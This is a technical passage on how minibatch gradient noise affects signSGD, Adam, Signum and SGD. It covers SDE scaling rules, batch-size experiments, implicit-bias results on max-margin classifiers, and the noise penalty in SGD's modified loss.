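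It also fails when β2 is low, because the current gradient then affects its own denominator. For example, the skewed gradient from the previous section is −1 with probability 0.9 and +10 with probability 0.1. With one example per batch, signSGD (the β2 = 0 case) moves on average by 0.8η in the wrong direction. Adam without momentum at β2 = 0.999 moves on average by about 0.03η in the right direction, since a single +10 barely changes its denominator. At β2 = 0.95, each +10 raises the denominator enough to shrink its own step, and the average step is slightly in the wrong direction.

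### Stochastic differential equations

To study whole training runs, researchers often replace the optimiser's discrete steps with a stochastic differential equation (SDE), which describes random motion in continuous time. Its drift term gives the average velocity and its diffusion term gives the size of the random fluctuations. If one SGD step takes time η, the equation for SGD is

dθ = −g dt + √(η/b) · Σ^(1/2) dW,

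where W is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. Noise enters only the diffusion term. The learning rate and batch size appear only as the ratio η/b, so multiplying both by the same factor leaves the equation unchanged. This is the linear scaling rule for SGD.

Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*, derived SDEs for Adam and for RMSprop, which is essentially Adam without momentum. The derivation allows non-Gaussian noise but requires low skew and bounded moments, which excludes heavy tails (frequent extreme values). It also requires the noise to be much larger than the gradient, and the paper shows that no SDE approximation exists in the opposite case. When the noise is this large, Adam's denominator depends only on the noise, so the SDEs cover only the small-r_j limit, not the transition to sign descent.

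A simplified case shows where the square-root scaling rule comes from. Suppose the gradient is constant and every component has the same noise. When noise dominates, each RMSprop step is roughly η·√b·ĝ_j/σ_j. After k steps the parameter has moved by kη·√b·g_j/σ_j on average, with variance kη². If the batch size is multiplied by κ and the number of steps is divided by κ, so that training uses the same number of examples, both quantities stay the same when η is multiplied by √κ. For the full Adam algorithm, the rule also multiplies 1 − β1 and 1 − β2 by κ and divides ε by √κ. For a batch four times as large, η doubles, β1 falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and β2 from 0.999 to 0.996, so that the running averages cover the same number of examples as before. Starting from β1 = 0.9, the rule can be applied only up to a tenfold increase in batch size, where β1 reaches zero.

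In their experiments on CIFAR-10, raising the batch from 256 to 8,192 changed performance by at most 3%. In larger experiments, small-batch and large-batch models differed by at most 1.5% in test accuracy on images and 0.5 in perplexity on text. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.)

Malladi and colleagues also tested the SDE by training with extra noise. They combined two minibatch gradients with weights that sum to 1, which keeps the average gradient the same. Weights of −0.82 and 1.82, for example, double the standard deviation of the noise. To compensate for this doubling, they halved the learning rate, moved the decay rates closer to 1 and took four times as many steps, which should leave the SDE unchanged. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, training with up to eight times the noise closely matched the original run, including its test accuracy. They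 conclude that heavy-tailed noise, if present, is not crucial for good generalisation.

The SDEs of Monzio Compagnoni, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs*, need weaker assumptions. The noise must have a smooth, bounded probability density, but it may be small compared with the gradient, and in their signSGD analysis its variance may even be infinite. For signSGD with Gaussian noise, the drift is the average sign step given above. They divide it into three phases, which in terms of r_j are:

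| r_j | Behaviour of signSGD |
|---|---|
| above 2.1 | full-batch sign descent |
| 1.4 to 2.1 | transition between the two |
| below 1.4 | gradient descent divided by the noise level |

These phases approximate a smooth curve, and the boundaries between them are loose. At r_j = 1.4, the small-r_j formula gives an average step of 1.13η, but the true value is 0.84η. Different parameters can be in different phases at the same time.

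The phases matter near a minimum, where gradients shrink and noise dominates. On a quadratic loss, noise slows signSGD in proportion to σ_j but does not change how fast SGD approaches the minimum. With a constant learning rate, neither method converges exactly to the minimum. The variance of a parameter around it is proportional to σ_j²/b for SGD and to σ_j/√b for signSGD, so signSGD is more robust when noise is high, while SGD can reach a lower loss when noise is low.

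Heavy tails matter little to signSGD because a small gradient changes the sign of the minibatch gradient only when the noise is close to zero. For small gradients, the drift is proportional to the probability density of the noise at zero. With noise of unit scale, the ratio of drift to gradient is 0.80 for Gaussian noise and 0.71 for Student's t noise with two degrees of freedom, which has infinite variance and would make SGD diverge.

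For AdamW, Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues keep the squared gradient in the denominator alongside the noise. Their scaling rule also doubles η for a fourfold batch, but it lowers β1 only from 0.9 to 0.8 and β2 from 0.999 to 0.998, and it doubles the weight-decay coefficient. The rules differ because Malladi and colleagues aim to keep the whole trajectory the same, whereas Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues aim to preserve a bound on the final loss and the relative speeds of the parameters and running averages. Based on tests with a 160-million-parameter language model, Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues say their rule may work better in practice, but they see no general reason to prefer either.

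### Exact results for linear regression

SDEs hold approximately for small learning rates, and their convergence results are mostly bounds. In linear regression, one can calculate the loss curve itself. Xiao, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Exact risk curves of signSGD in High-Dimensions*, studied one-pass training with Gaussian inputs and noisy labels. They proved that, as the number of parameters d grows, the population loss of signSGD follows a deterministic curve given by a system of ordinary differential equations. The match was already close at d = 500. The equations also described linear regression on CIFAR-10 images and film reviews well, although neither dataset is Gaussian.

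One analysis separates the difference between signSGD and SGD into four effects. The effective learning rate of signSGD falls as the typical gradient grows, and signSGD also changes the correlations in the gradient noise, rescales each parameter's update, and responds differently to the distribution of label errors.

This last effect determines whether signSGD or SGD reduces the loss faster when all inputs are independent and have equal variance. With Gaussian label errors and the best learning rate for each method at every moment, signSGD reduces the excess loss at only 4/π², or about 41%, of SGD's rate. With sufficiently heavy-tailed errors, signSGD is faster. Errors that are never close to zero are the worst case for signSGD. For example, if every label is wrong by exactly +1 or −1, then once the model's own prediction error is well below 1, the label error determines the sign of nearly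 every single-example gradient, and signSGD stops improving while SGD continues. Larger batches reduce this problem because averaging several examples produces values near zero.

Rescaling helps signSGD when the inputs have very different variances. If half of a set of uncorrelated inputs have variance 1 and half have variance 10,000, the quantity that governs convergence time is about 5,000 for SGD and 50 for signSGD. This benefit requires the variance to differ between individual parameters. A random rotation of the inputs gives every parameter nearly the same variance, so the rescaling no longer helps.

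Balles and Hennig found the same dependence in quadratic problems with 100 parameters. When curvature varied widely between directions, signSGD clearly outperformed SGD if those directions lined up with the parameters, but the two performed about equally after a random rotation. When curvature was similar in every direction, SGD was far better without noise, and adding noise removed most of its advantage. They cite 1988 measurements on simple networks to judge how realistic alignment is. In those networks, the diagonal of the curvature matrix held 10% to 60% of the total size of its entries, whereas the average for a randomly rotated problem with 100 parameters would be about 1.6%.

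*Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression* (2026) extends this approach to how loss falls as computation grows. When gradient noise is the bottleneck, signSGD's loss falls more steeply with computation than SGD's. A heuristic calculation suggests that Adam follows the same scaling law as signSGD when β2 is close enough to 1, and an experiment with Adam produced matching exponents.

### Removing the noise from real networks

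The theory implies that larger batches should speed up sign-based methods, up to a point, without increasing SGD's progress per step. Kunstner and colleagues had tested this while examining a 2020 proposal by Jingzhao Zhang and colleagues that Adam beats SGD on language tasks because it copes better with heavy-tailed gradient noise. If that explanation is right, Adam's advantage should shrink as batches grow and disappear when a batch contains the whole dataset.

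Kunstner and colleagues trained models on five tasks, using five batch sizes for each. They tuned a constant learning rate separately for every batch size, ran three random seeds, and tested each optimiser with and without momentum. Because full-batch steps take a lot of computation, they stopped the small-batch runs early to compare losses after similar numbers of steps.

| Task and model | Smallest batch | Steps | Full batch | Steps |
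|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank text, small transformer | 16 | 3,320 | 26,520 | 3,200 |
| WikiText-2 text, Transformer-XL | 20 | 815 | 16,240 | 320 |
| SQuAD questions, DistilBERT | 32 | 2,741 | 87,680 | 60 |
| CIFAR-10 images, ResNet18 | 64 | 781 | 50,000 | 768 |
| MNIST digits, small convolutional network | 256 | 936 | 60,000 | 800 |

On the language tasks, the gap in training loss between SGD and Adam grew with the batch size and was largest at full batch. Beyond a certain batch size, further increases barely changed SGD's loss curve, while Adam reached a similar or lower loss in fewer steps. This is strong evidence that heavy-tailed noise is not the main cause of Adam's advantage, at least with large batches.

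Sign descent, the weakest method at small batches, improved the most as batch size grew. At full batch with momentum, it closed most of the gap between SGD and Adam, and on some problems it beat Adam. Dividing the whole gradient by its length also helped, but the gains levelled off at a smaller batch size, and sign descent did better at full batch. Adjusting each component separately therefore has a benefit beyond controlling the overall step length. The same pattern held without dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network and is another source of noise.

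The Penn Treebank comparison is the cleanest language result because its runs took almost the same number of steps. The full-batch run on SQuAD took 60 steps, so it covers only the very beginning of training. The pattern is weaker on images. ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 gained as much from larger batches with SGD as with Adam, possibly because the network uses batch normalisation, which rescales activations within each batch.

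### Later work on the gap between Adam and SGD

If larger batches help Adam more than SGD, the gap between them should shrink as batches get smaller. *Is your batch size the problem?* (Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto, 2025) confirmed this with a 160-million-parameter language model trained on 1.3 billion tokens. With well-tuned momentum and learning rate, SGD matched Adam at a batch of 64 sequences but fell behind at 256 and 1,024. SGD could also beat Adam in a 410-million-parameter model with batches of 8 and a one-billion-parameter model with batches of 16.

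Part of the gap between Adam and SGD at large batch sizes comes from taking fewer steps. At a fixed token budget, a batch of 1,024 allows one sixteenth as many steps as a batch of 64. When Srećković and colleagues trained for more steps, SGD caught up considerably. They explain the gap by how drift changes with batch size b: signSGD's drift grows with √b until the signs become reliable, while SGD's does not grow. To test whether the direction or the length of SGD's step was responsible for its poor performance at large batches, they combined the direction of one optimiser's step with the length of the other's. Adam's direction with SGD's length performed about as well as Adam, and SGD's direction with Adam's length performed about as badly as SGD.

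Rare words are another possible explanation for the gap between SGD and Adam. *Provable Benefit of SignGD* (2025) cites a 2024 finding by Kunstner and colleagues that SGD makes slow progress on infrequent tokens, which together account for much of the loss in language modelling. Srećković and colleagues found the same slow progress at a batch size of 1,024 but not at 64, although the data were equally unbalanced, so unbalanced data alone cannot explain the gap.

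None of this explains why Adam is better than sign descent when batches are small. The natural candidate is the factor 2p − 1, which shortens steps whose sign is unreliable. Dadsetan and colleagues tested it directly with an optimiser called ZEMA, which estimates r_j for each parameter from the spread of example gradients within the current batch, converts it into 2Φ(r_j) − 1 with the appropriate sign, and averages the result over time. For a parameter with zero full gradient, this step's mean square before averaging is one third that of a sign step.

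They trained a 162-million-parameter language model on 3.2 billion tokens with batches of 256 sequences and three seeds per optimiser. The final validation perplexities were:

| Optimiser | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|
| ZEMA | 22.2 |
| AdamW | 22.8 |
| Signum | 25.3 |
| RMSProp | 26.7 |
| Lion, a variant of Signum | 29.1 |

ZEMA and Signum both store one running average per parameter, so the difference of 3.1 between them supports the view that scaling steps by their reliability accounts for much of Adam's advantage over sign descent. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because ZEMA used AdamW's learning rate, eight times Signum's. The ranking of ZEMA and AdamW depends on when training stops. AdamW was 21.5 perplexity points ahead after 0.26 billion tokens, but ZEMA overtook it after about 1.1 billion.

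## Which separating classifier noisy training reaches

Suppose a training set has two examples, whose gradients for some parameter are −3 and +1. The full-batch component is −1, so gradient descent would raise the parameter. With one example per batch, signSGD raises it by η on the first example and lowers it by η on the second, so after an epoch the parameter is back where it started. The table shows how far other optimisers move it, assuming that the gradients stay the same during the epoch and the running averages have settled.

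| Optimiser | Two full-batch steps | One epoch with one example per batch |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 2η | 2η |
| signSGD | 2η | 0 |
| Signum, β = 0.9 | 2η | 2η |
| Adam, β2 near 1 | 2η | 0.89η |

Signum moves as far with single examples as with the full batch, because its running average of the gradients alternates between about −1.1 and −0.9 and so always has the same sign as the full gradient. Adam moves less than half as far with single examples as with the full batch, because it divides by the root mean square of the single-example gradients, which is √5, instead of by 1.

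A higher learning rate can't make up for the lost movement in every parameter at once, because the share of its step that a parameter loses depends on how much its gradient varies between examples. Another parameter, whose gradient is −1 on both examples, also has a full-batch component of −1. Full-batch Adam therefore moves the two parameters equally, but single-example Adam moves this one by 2η per epoch, more than twice as far as the other. Over a long run the two versions of Adam can end at different models. Researchers have proved which models they reach for linear classification.

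### Two kinds of margin

A set of examples is linearly separable if some weight vector w classifies all of them correctly. If x_i is the i-th input multiplied by its label, +1 or −1, then w classifies that example correctly when w·x_i > 0. The logistic loss on the example is log(1 + e^(−w·x_i)), which is positive for every finite w. Once w separates the data, scaling it up always lowers the loss, so the weights grow without limit during training, though only their direction affects the predicted classes.

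Many directions usually separate the data. The margin of a classifier is the smallest value of w·x_i divided by the size of w, and the max-margin classifier has the largest margin. The ℓ2 margin uses the ordinary length of w as its size, and the ℓ∞ margin uses the largest absolute weight. With a single example (1, 2), the ℓ2 max-margin direction is (1, 2) and the ℓ∞ one is (1, 1). In the earlier regression example, gradient descent also moved along (1, 2) and sign descent along (1, 1).

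In 2018 Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent on separable data converges to the ℓ2 max-margin direction. Late in training, each example moves w in the direction of x_i by an amount roughly proportional to e^(−w·x_i), so the examples closest to the boundary, the support vectors, cause almost all of the movement. The weights therefore approach a positive combination of support vectors, which characterises the ℓ2 max-margin solution. In 2019 Nacson and colleagues showed that minibatch SGD reaches the same classifier at any batch size if the learning rate is small enough.

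Gradient noise does not change which separating classifier SGD reaches, because the noise fades as training goes on. Once an example has a large value of w·x_i, its gradient is nearly zero, and so is its contribution to the noise. But the noise need not shrink relative to the full-batch gradient, since both come from the same examples. The steps of SignSGD and Adam do not depend on the gradient's overall size, so noise can affect them as much at the end of training as at the start.

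*The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that full-batch Adam instead converges to the maximum ℓ∞ margin, for learning rates that fall to zero slowly enough that their sum is infinite. As the steps get smaller, the gradient changes very little relative to its size over the period that the running averages cover, so Adam's update approaches sign descent. Sign descent increases the margin as fast as possible for a given growth in the largest weight, so it favours the ℓ∞ margin.

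The proof leaves out ε, the small constant in Adam's denominator. On separable data the gradients eventually fall far below any fixed ε, so Adam divides every component by nearly the same number and behaves like gradient descent. Earlier work had shown that Adam with ε therefore ends at the ℓ2 max-margin classifier. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) reconciles the two results by calculating how long each phase lasts. When the learning rate falls as 1/√t, the updates become gradient-like after a number of steps proportional to log²(1/ε), a quantity that is about 340 at the usual ε of 10⁻⁸. At that point the classifier still has nearly the largest possible ℓ∞ margin. Turning it toward the ℓ2 solution takes a number of steps that grows as a power of 1/ε, because the weights are already large and gradient-like steps change them only logarithmically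 with the number of steps. The constants and the power are unknown, but the ℓ∞ phase can outlast any practical training run. *Stability Annealing Selects the Implicit Bias of Smoothed Sign Descent* (2026) shows that shrinking ε during training can lead to solutions between the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 ones, depending on how fast it shrinks.

Weight decay does not remove the ℓ∞ preference either. AdamW shrinks each weight by a fraction ηλ at every step, where λ here is the weight-decay coefficient. A full-batch step is at most about η, so the shrinkage cancels a step of that size when the weight's magnitude reaches 1/λ. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, proved that if full-batch AdamW converges on a convex loss, it reaches the lowest loss possible with no weight larger than 1/λ in magnitude.

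### Adam with one example per batch

All of these Adam results assume full batches. Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-Sample Adam on Separable Data*, asked whether the ℓ∞ preference survives when each batch has one example. They trained a linear classifier on 10 random points in 50 dimensions. Full-batch Adam converged to the ℓ∞ max-margin direction, but single-example Adam converged to a different direction, closer to the ℓ2 max-margin direction. The result was the same whether they drew examples at random, reshuffled them every epoch or cycled through them in a fixed order. Their proofs cover the fixed order, for Adam without ε and with β1 ≤ β2.

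The difference comes from the running average of squared gradients, which includes the noise when each batch has one example. A smaller learning rate does not remove the difference, because the gradients vary between examples even when the weights barely move. For β2 near 1, an epoch of single-example steps moves parameter j by an amount proportional to r_j/√(1 + r_j²), the factor from the previous section with b = 1. These steps can move the weights in a different direction from full-batch Adam whenever r_j differs between parameters.

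In some datasets Adam's denominator is the same for every parameter. Baek and colleagues use what they call scaled Rademacher data, in which all entries of an example have the same absolute value. Their main example has four points:

(1, 1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2, −2), (3, 3, −3, −3) and (4, −4, 4, −4).

The gradient of a single example is a multiple of the example, whose entries all have the same magnitude, so the squared gradient is the same for all four parameters. Single-example Adam therefore reduces to gradient descent with slightly different weights on the examples. Baek and colleagues proved that it reaches the ℓ2 max-margin classifier on such data for any β1 ≤ β2, provided the loss goes to zero and the learning rate falls as 1/t^a with 2/3 < a ≤ 1.

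For the four points, the ℓ2 max-margin direction is (19, 13, 11, 5). Several directions, including (8, 8, 7, 1), have the largest ℓ∞ margin. A new input (−5, 5, 1, 0) scores −19 with the ℓ2 direction and +7 with (8, 8, 7, 1), so the two classifiers assign it to different classes. In the experiment, full-batch Adam converged to an ℓ∞ solution and single-example Adam to the ℓ2 solution.

Single-example Adam can still keep the ℓ∞ preference on other datasets. In another four-point dataset, example k has a large entry in position k (1, 2, 4 or 8) and 0.1 everywhere else. The ℓ∞ max-margin direction is (1, 1, 1, 1), and the example with the entry 1 is much closer to the boundary than the others. Late in training, that example supplies almost the entire gradient, so σ_j is the same multiple of |g_j| for every parameter. Adam therefore shortens all steps equally and still moves along the sign vector.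 In the experiments, it reached the ℓ∞ solution.

Most datasets lie between these cases. Let c_i be the share of example i in the late gradient, which is zero unless example i is a support vector. If β2 is close to 1, the limiting direction solves

minimise s_1·w_1² + … + s_d·w_d² subject to w·x_i ≥ 1 for every i,

where s_k is the square root of the sum over examples of c_i²·x_ik². A parameter with large single-example gradients has a large s_k, which makes it costly to use. With all s_k equal this is the ordinary ℓ2 problem. The difficulty is that the shares c_i determine the problem, and the solution of the problem determines the shares. Baek and colleagues proved that consistent shares always exist and that the limit of their simplified algorithm corresponds to one such set, assuming that its direction converges and that the support vectors are linearly independent. To find the shares,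 they start with equal ones, solve the problem, read off the new shares and repeat. This settled within 20 rounds and correctly predicted the direction of single-example Adam on the random data, although they have no proof that the procedure always settles.

The prediction holds only when β2 is large. With β1 = 0.1, lowering β2 from 0.9 to 0.5 and then 0.1 moved the solution further from the predicted one each time, while changing β1 at β2 = 0.95 made no difference. On the ten random points, the solution moved steadily toward the ℓ∞ solution as the batch size grew from 1 to 2, 5 and 10, but no theorem covers the intermediate sizes.

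Baek and colleagues suggest that losing the ℓ∞ preference could explain why Adam's advantage over SGD shrinks at small batch sizes. This explanation fits the observed trend, but in their language-model comparisons, Srećković and colleagues measured how far the loss falls within a fixed amount of training, whereas these theorems describe the direction of the weights long after the model has fitted every example.

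### Averaging before taking the sign

Signum can keep the ℓ∞ preference at any batch size. Baek and colleagues proved that its ℓ∞ margin eventually comes as close as desired to the maximum if β is close enough to 1. On the ten random points, smaller batches needed a β closer to 1, and β = 0.99 was enough for batches of 5, 2 and 1.

The theorem requires much more averaging than the experiment did. Let m be the number of batches per epoch, D the largest sum of absolute entries in any example and δ the allowed shortfall in the margin. For small δ, 1 − β must be below δ/(2D·m(m − 1)). For the scaled Rademacher points, with one example per batch and a shortfall of 0.3 from the best margin of 3, β must exceed 0.9992, which is an average over about 1,280 steps or 320 epochs. With 391 batches per epoch, as for CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, the condition always requires an average over more than 1,500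 epochs, while the usual β = 0.9 averages over about ten steps. An average this long is in effect a full-batch gradient. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so it does not show that ordinary momentum fails.

*The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (Li, Tang and Zou, 2026) extends the analysis to random reshuffling, multiclass classification and a family of optimisers. Each optimiser converts the minibatch gradient, or its running average, into a step of fixed size in some norm. The ℓ∞ norm gives signSGD and Signum, the ℓ2 norm gives normalised SGD (which divides the gradient by its length), and the spectral norm gives Muon, a newer optimiser for weight matrices.

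Without momentum, their guarantee holds only when a batch contains the whole dataset. A two-example case shows that smaller batches can fail. After multiplying each input by its label, the examples are (1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 1). The weights (1, 1) separate them, and full-batch sign descent from zero finds that direction in one step. With one example per batch, signSGD moves w by (η, −η) on the first example and by (−η, η) on the second. Starting from zero, the weights therefore always have the form (s, −s), which gives the examples scores of 1.1s and −1.1s. At least one example is always misclassified or on the boundary, whatever the learning rates and the order of the examples. This is the cancellation from the start of the section, occurring in both components at once.

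Momentum restores most of the full-batch result because the noise of the shuffled batches sums to nearly zero over an epoch. Li and colleagues guarantee a margin of at least

γ − 2(1 − β1)·m(m² − 1)·R

in the long run, whenever this is positive. Here γ is the best possible margin and R is the largest sum of absolute entries in any example. Larger batches (smaller m) and more momentum both reduce the loss of margin, so one can replace the other. Since m enters roughly as a cube, halving the batch size requires 1 − β1 to be about eight times smaller. Momentum also has a cost: their bounds on the time to reach a given margin grow with m/(1 − β1).

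The experiments tested the theory on 200 random points in ten classes, with batches of 20 or 200. Normalised SGD without momentum reached the ℓ2 max-margin classifier at full batch but not with batches of 20. It came closer with β1 = 0.5 and reached the classifier with β1 = 0.99. The bound is again pessimistic, since it would require β1 above 0.998 with ten batches per epoch. Because normalised SGD also fails, the problem is not specific to taking signs. Plain SGD favours the same classifier and still reaches it with small batches, so the problem comes from fixing the size of each step before the noise has averaged out.

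Removing the noise while keeping the small batches tests its role more directly. Variance reduction does this by storing a copy of the weights, and their full-batch gradient, at the start of each epoch. At every step, the optimiser computes the minibatch gradient at the current weights, subtracts the same minibatch's gradient at the stored weights, and adds the stored full-batch gradient. If the weights have moved little, the noise in the two minibatch gradients almost cancels. In the opening example, both steps would then use a gradient near −1. Li and colleagues proved that this method recovers the exact full-batch max-margin solution for every batch size, with or without momentum, although their time bounds are longer. Their experiments in the linear setting gave the same result for all three norms' optimisers, and a two-layer network trained on 1,000 handwritten digits behaved qualitatively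 similarly.

Noise can also change the solution without producing any wrong signs. In the paper's last example, each class has its own input feature, which is positive for examples of that class and zero for all others. With one example per batch, signSGD changes a feature's weights only when an example of that class is drawn. It classifies the training data correctly, but its final weights are proportional to the number of examples in each class and do not depend on the size of the feature values. A class with nine times as many examples gets weights nine times as large. Full-batch sign descent changes the weights for every feature at each step, and its max-margin solution depends on the hardest examples, however few they are.

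### Memorised noise in a two-layer network

A different max-margin classifier may or may not do better on new data. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks*, studied a case where batch size determines the test error of a small two-layer convolutional network. Their artificial images have two patches. One contains a feature, a single coordinate equal to the label, +1 or −1. The other contains random values in s randomly chosen coordinates, which are almost never the same for two examples, plus a weak copy of the feature with the wrong sign. The network should respond to the feature, but it can also fit the training set by memorising each example's random values.

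Zou and colleagues showed in 2023 that full-batch gradient descent learns the feature in a very similar model. All examples contribute to the feature's gradient, but only one contributes to the gradient of each random coordinate, so the feature's gradient is much larger. Adam removes this advantage because it moves every coordinate by about η per step, whatever the size of its gradient. Each example has one feature coordinate and s random ones, so the network's response to the feature grows by about η per step, while its response to the example's random patch grows by about η·s·σ_p, where σ_p is the typical size of the random values. In the experiments s was 100 and σ_p was 0.1, so memorisation was about ten times as fast as feature learning.

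As the response to the random patches grows, the gradient from the weak reversed copy exceeds the gradient from the true feature, and Adam starts to learn the feature with the wrong sign. Training error still reaches zero because the memorised values are enough to classify the training images, but those values are useless on new images.

Small batches speed up learning of the feature relative to the random patches. The feature is in every image, so its coordinate moves at every step, whereas an example's random coordinates receive a gradient only once per epoch, when that example is in the batch. If Adam behaves like signSGD, as in the proof, then with 200 examples and batches of 2, the response to the feature grows by 100η per epoch and the response to a random patch by about 10η. With batches of 100, an epoch has only two steps, so the response to the feature grows by 2η, while the response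 to a random patch still grows by about 10η. In terms of r_j, the feature coordinate is gradient-dominated and the random coordinates are noise-dominated, so minibatch noise slows the parameters whose gradients disagree across examples or are zero for most of them.

Small-batch training also relies on weight decay, which gradually erases what the network has memorised. Between visits to an example, decay is the only force on that example's random coordinates. Large-batch training has no such intervals, and by the time decay becomes important, the network has already learned the wrong pattern and settles into a nearby minimum. The theorems for small batches assume some weight decay, so their results depend on the combination and not on noise alone. The decay must not be too strong. Adam with an ordinary weight penalty adds the penalty's gradient to the loss gradient before dividing by a running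 estimate of the gradient's size, so a large penalty dominates every step and keeps the weights near their starting values. AdamW applies the decay separately and tolerates much larger coefficients.

On the artificial data, both optimisers reached zero training error at both batch sizes, but their test errors were very different:

| Optimiser | Weight decay | Test error, batch of 100 | Test error, batch of 2 |
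|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0.00001 | 95.5% | 0% |
| AdamW | 0.01 | 54.9% | 0% |

An error of 95.5% on a two-class problem is far worse than guessing, which is what a reversed feature should produce.

Tang and colleagues also trained two image networks, VGG16 and ResNet18, on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation. For each batch size from 16 to 8,192, they took the best of three learning rates. Test error rose sharply beyond a certain batch size with both Adam and AdamW, and this held across five random seeds. These runs are weaker evidence for the theory than the artificial ones. All lasted 100 epochs, which is 312,500 steps with batches of 16 but at most 700 with batches of 8,192, and the largest learning rate tried was 0.0005 at every batch size. By the square-root scaling rule, the learning rate for the largest batch should be about 23 times that for the smallest. The large-batch networks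 may therefore have done badly because they took too few steps, and steps that were too small, rather than because they lacked noise. The same objection applies to the runs on a subset of ImageNet, which used a single learning rate for batches from 64 to 32,768.

### Distance from deep networks

The max-margin theorems describe the limit of endless training on data that the model can fit perfectly. Convergence to this limit can be very slow. With a learning rate proportional to 1/t, the bounds of Li and colleagues shrink only as 1/log t. Real training stops much earlier, usually with weight decay that keeps the weights from growing indefinitely. Language modelling also violates the separability assumption, because the same words can be followed by different words. The loss and the gradient noise therefore both stay above zero, including for SGD.

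A linear model's loss also has a simpler shape than a deep network's. The linear model has fixed input features, while a deep network learns its features, and the optimiser can influence which ones. Tsilivis and colleagues extended the full-batch margin results to networks whose output scales with a power of the weights, but they proved only that training approaches a point satisfying the optimality conditions of a margin problem, which may not have the largest margin. The corresponding minibatch results for Adam cover linear classifiers and Tang and colleagues' two-layer model.

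Even where the theory identifies the classifier that training reaches, it does not establish whether that classifier is more accurate on new data than the alternatives. Fan and Szepesvári found that Adam's slow drift from the ℓ∞ to the ℓ2 solution can improve or worsen accuracy on new examples, depending on the data distribution. Tang and colleagues chose a data model in which a single feature determines the label, which suits an optimiser that can concentrate on a few parameters. They also note that some modern image networks train well with large batches, contrary to their theorems' predictions, and suggest that architecture and normalisation layers may be responsible.

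## The penalty that noise adds in plain SGD

Minibatch noise can change the path of plain SGD because each step starts from a point that depends on the earlier minibatches. Over an epoch, this dependence adds a noise term to the modified loss, on top of the term that comes from finite steps alone. The noise does not change the average step or, on separable data, the final classifier.

### Finite steps

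With an infinitely small learning rate, gradient descent follows a smooth curve called gradient flow, whose velocity is −g. With a finite learning rate η, each step instead moves in a straight line for time η and so departs from the curve. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, calculated this error and expressed it as a term added to the loss.

Let H be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Along gradient flow the velocity changes at the rate Hg, so after a time η the flow has reached

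θ − ηg + (η²/2)·Hg,

apart from terms of order η³. Gradient descent reaches θ − ηg. Gradient flow on a slightly different loss, L + ηR, reaches

θ − ηg − η²∇R + (η²/2)·Hg,

which matches gradient descent if ∇R = Hg/2. Since the gradient of ‖g‖² is 2Hg, the solution is R = ‖g‖²/4, and the modified loss is

L + (η/4)·‖g‖².

For the loss θ²/2 and η = 0.2, each step of gradient descent multiplies θ by 0.8. Over the same time, gradient flow multiplies θ by 0.819 on the original loss and by 0.803 on the modified loss.

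Barrett and Dherin illustrate the effect with a model that has two weights, a and b, and predicts abx. With one training example, every pair of weights with the right product fits perfectly. If x = 1, gradient flow leaves a² − b² unchanged, whereas each step of gradient descent multiplies it by 1 − η²e², where e is the current prediction error. Larger learning rates therefore lead to weights that are closer in magnitude, and the perfect fits with weights of equal magnitude have the smallest norm and the lowest curvature.

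The penalty ‖g‖² is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so it cannot remove a minimum or help training escape one. It can only change which of several connected minima training reaches. Consistent with this, Barrett and Dherin found that networks trained on handwritten digits with larger learning rates had smaller gradients and higher test accuracy. They compared the networks at the point where each had its highest test accuracy.

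### What minibatches add

Samuel Smith, Benoit Dherin and colleagues extended the calculation to shuffled minibatches in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*. An epoch has m = N/b minibatches. Let ĝ_j and H_j be the gradient and Hessian of minibatch j at the starting point θ. By the time the optimiser uses minibatch j, the parameters have moved by −η times the sum of the earlier gradients, which changes the gradient of minibatch j by −ηH_j times that sum. At the end of the epoch the parameters are at

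θ − η·Σ_j ĝ_j + η²·Σ_j Σ_(k before j) H_j ĝ_k,

apart from terms of order m³η³. The first sum is mg in any order, since the noise of a shuffled epoch sums to zero. The double sum does depend on the order. Each minibatch comes before any other in half of all orders, so the average of the double sum is

½·Σ_(j≠k) H_j ĝ_k = (m²/2)·Hg − ½·Σ_j H_j ĝ_j.

Gradient flow over a time mη already contains the term (m²/2)·Hg. The modified loss has to supply the rest. Since H_j ĝ_j is half the gradient of ‖ĝ_j‖², matching the two paths as before gives

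L + (η/4) · (average of ‖ĝ_j‖² over the minibatches).

The deviations ĝ_j − g sum to zero, so the average squared length splits into ‖g‖² and the average squared deviation. Averaging over all ways of dividing the data into minibatches then gives

L + (η/4)·‖g‖² + (η/4) · (N − b)/(N − 1) · tr Σ/b.

The last term is the noise penalty. In the first section's example, the four per-example gradients are 4, −2, 4 and −2. In units of η/4, the finite-step penalty is then 1, and the noise penalty is 9 for batches of one, 3 for batches of two and 0 for the full batch.

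Apart from the correction factor, the noise penalty is λ times the finite-step penalty, where λ = B_simple/b, so the noise penalty dominates when the batch size b is well below B_simple. The total penalty then depends on η and b mainly through η/b, which agrees with the linear scaling rule for SGD.

The noise penalty is never negative, because it is an average of squares and its coefficient is positive for every learning rate and batch size. It also does not depend on sign agreement. Under Gaussian noise, a component with r_j = 0.1 has the wrong sign in 46% of minibatches. These errors cancel over the epoch, but the component's variance still adds 100 times as much to the penalty as its squared gradient does. Adam does not guarantee a non-negative penalty, because the noise also affects the denominator of its update.

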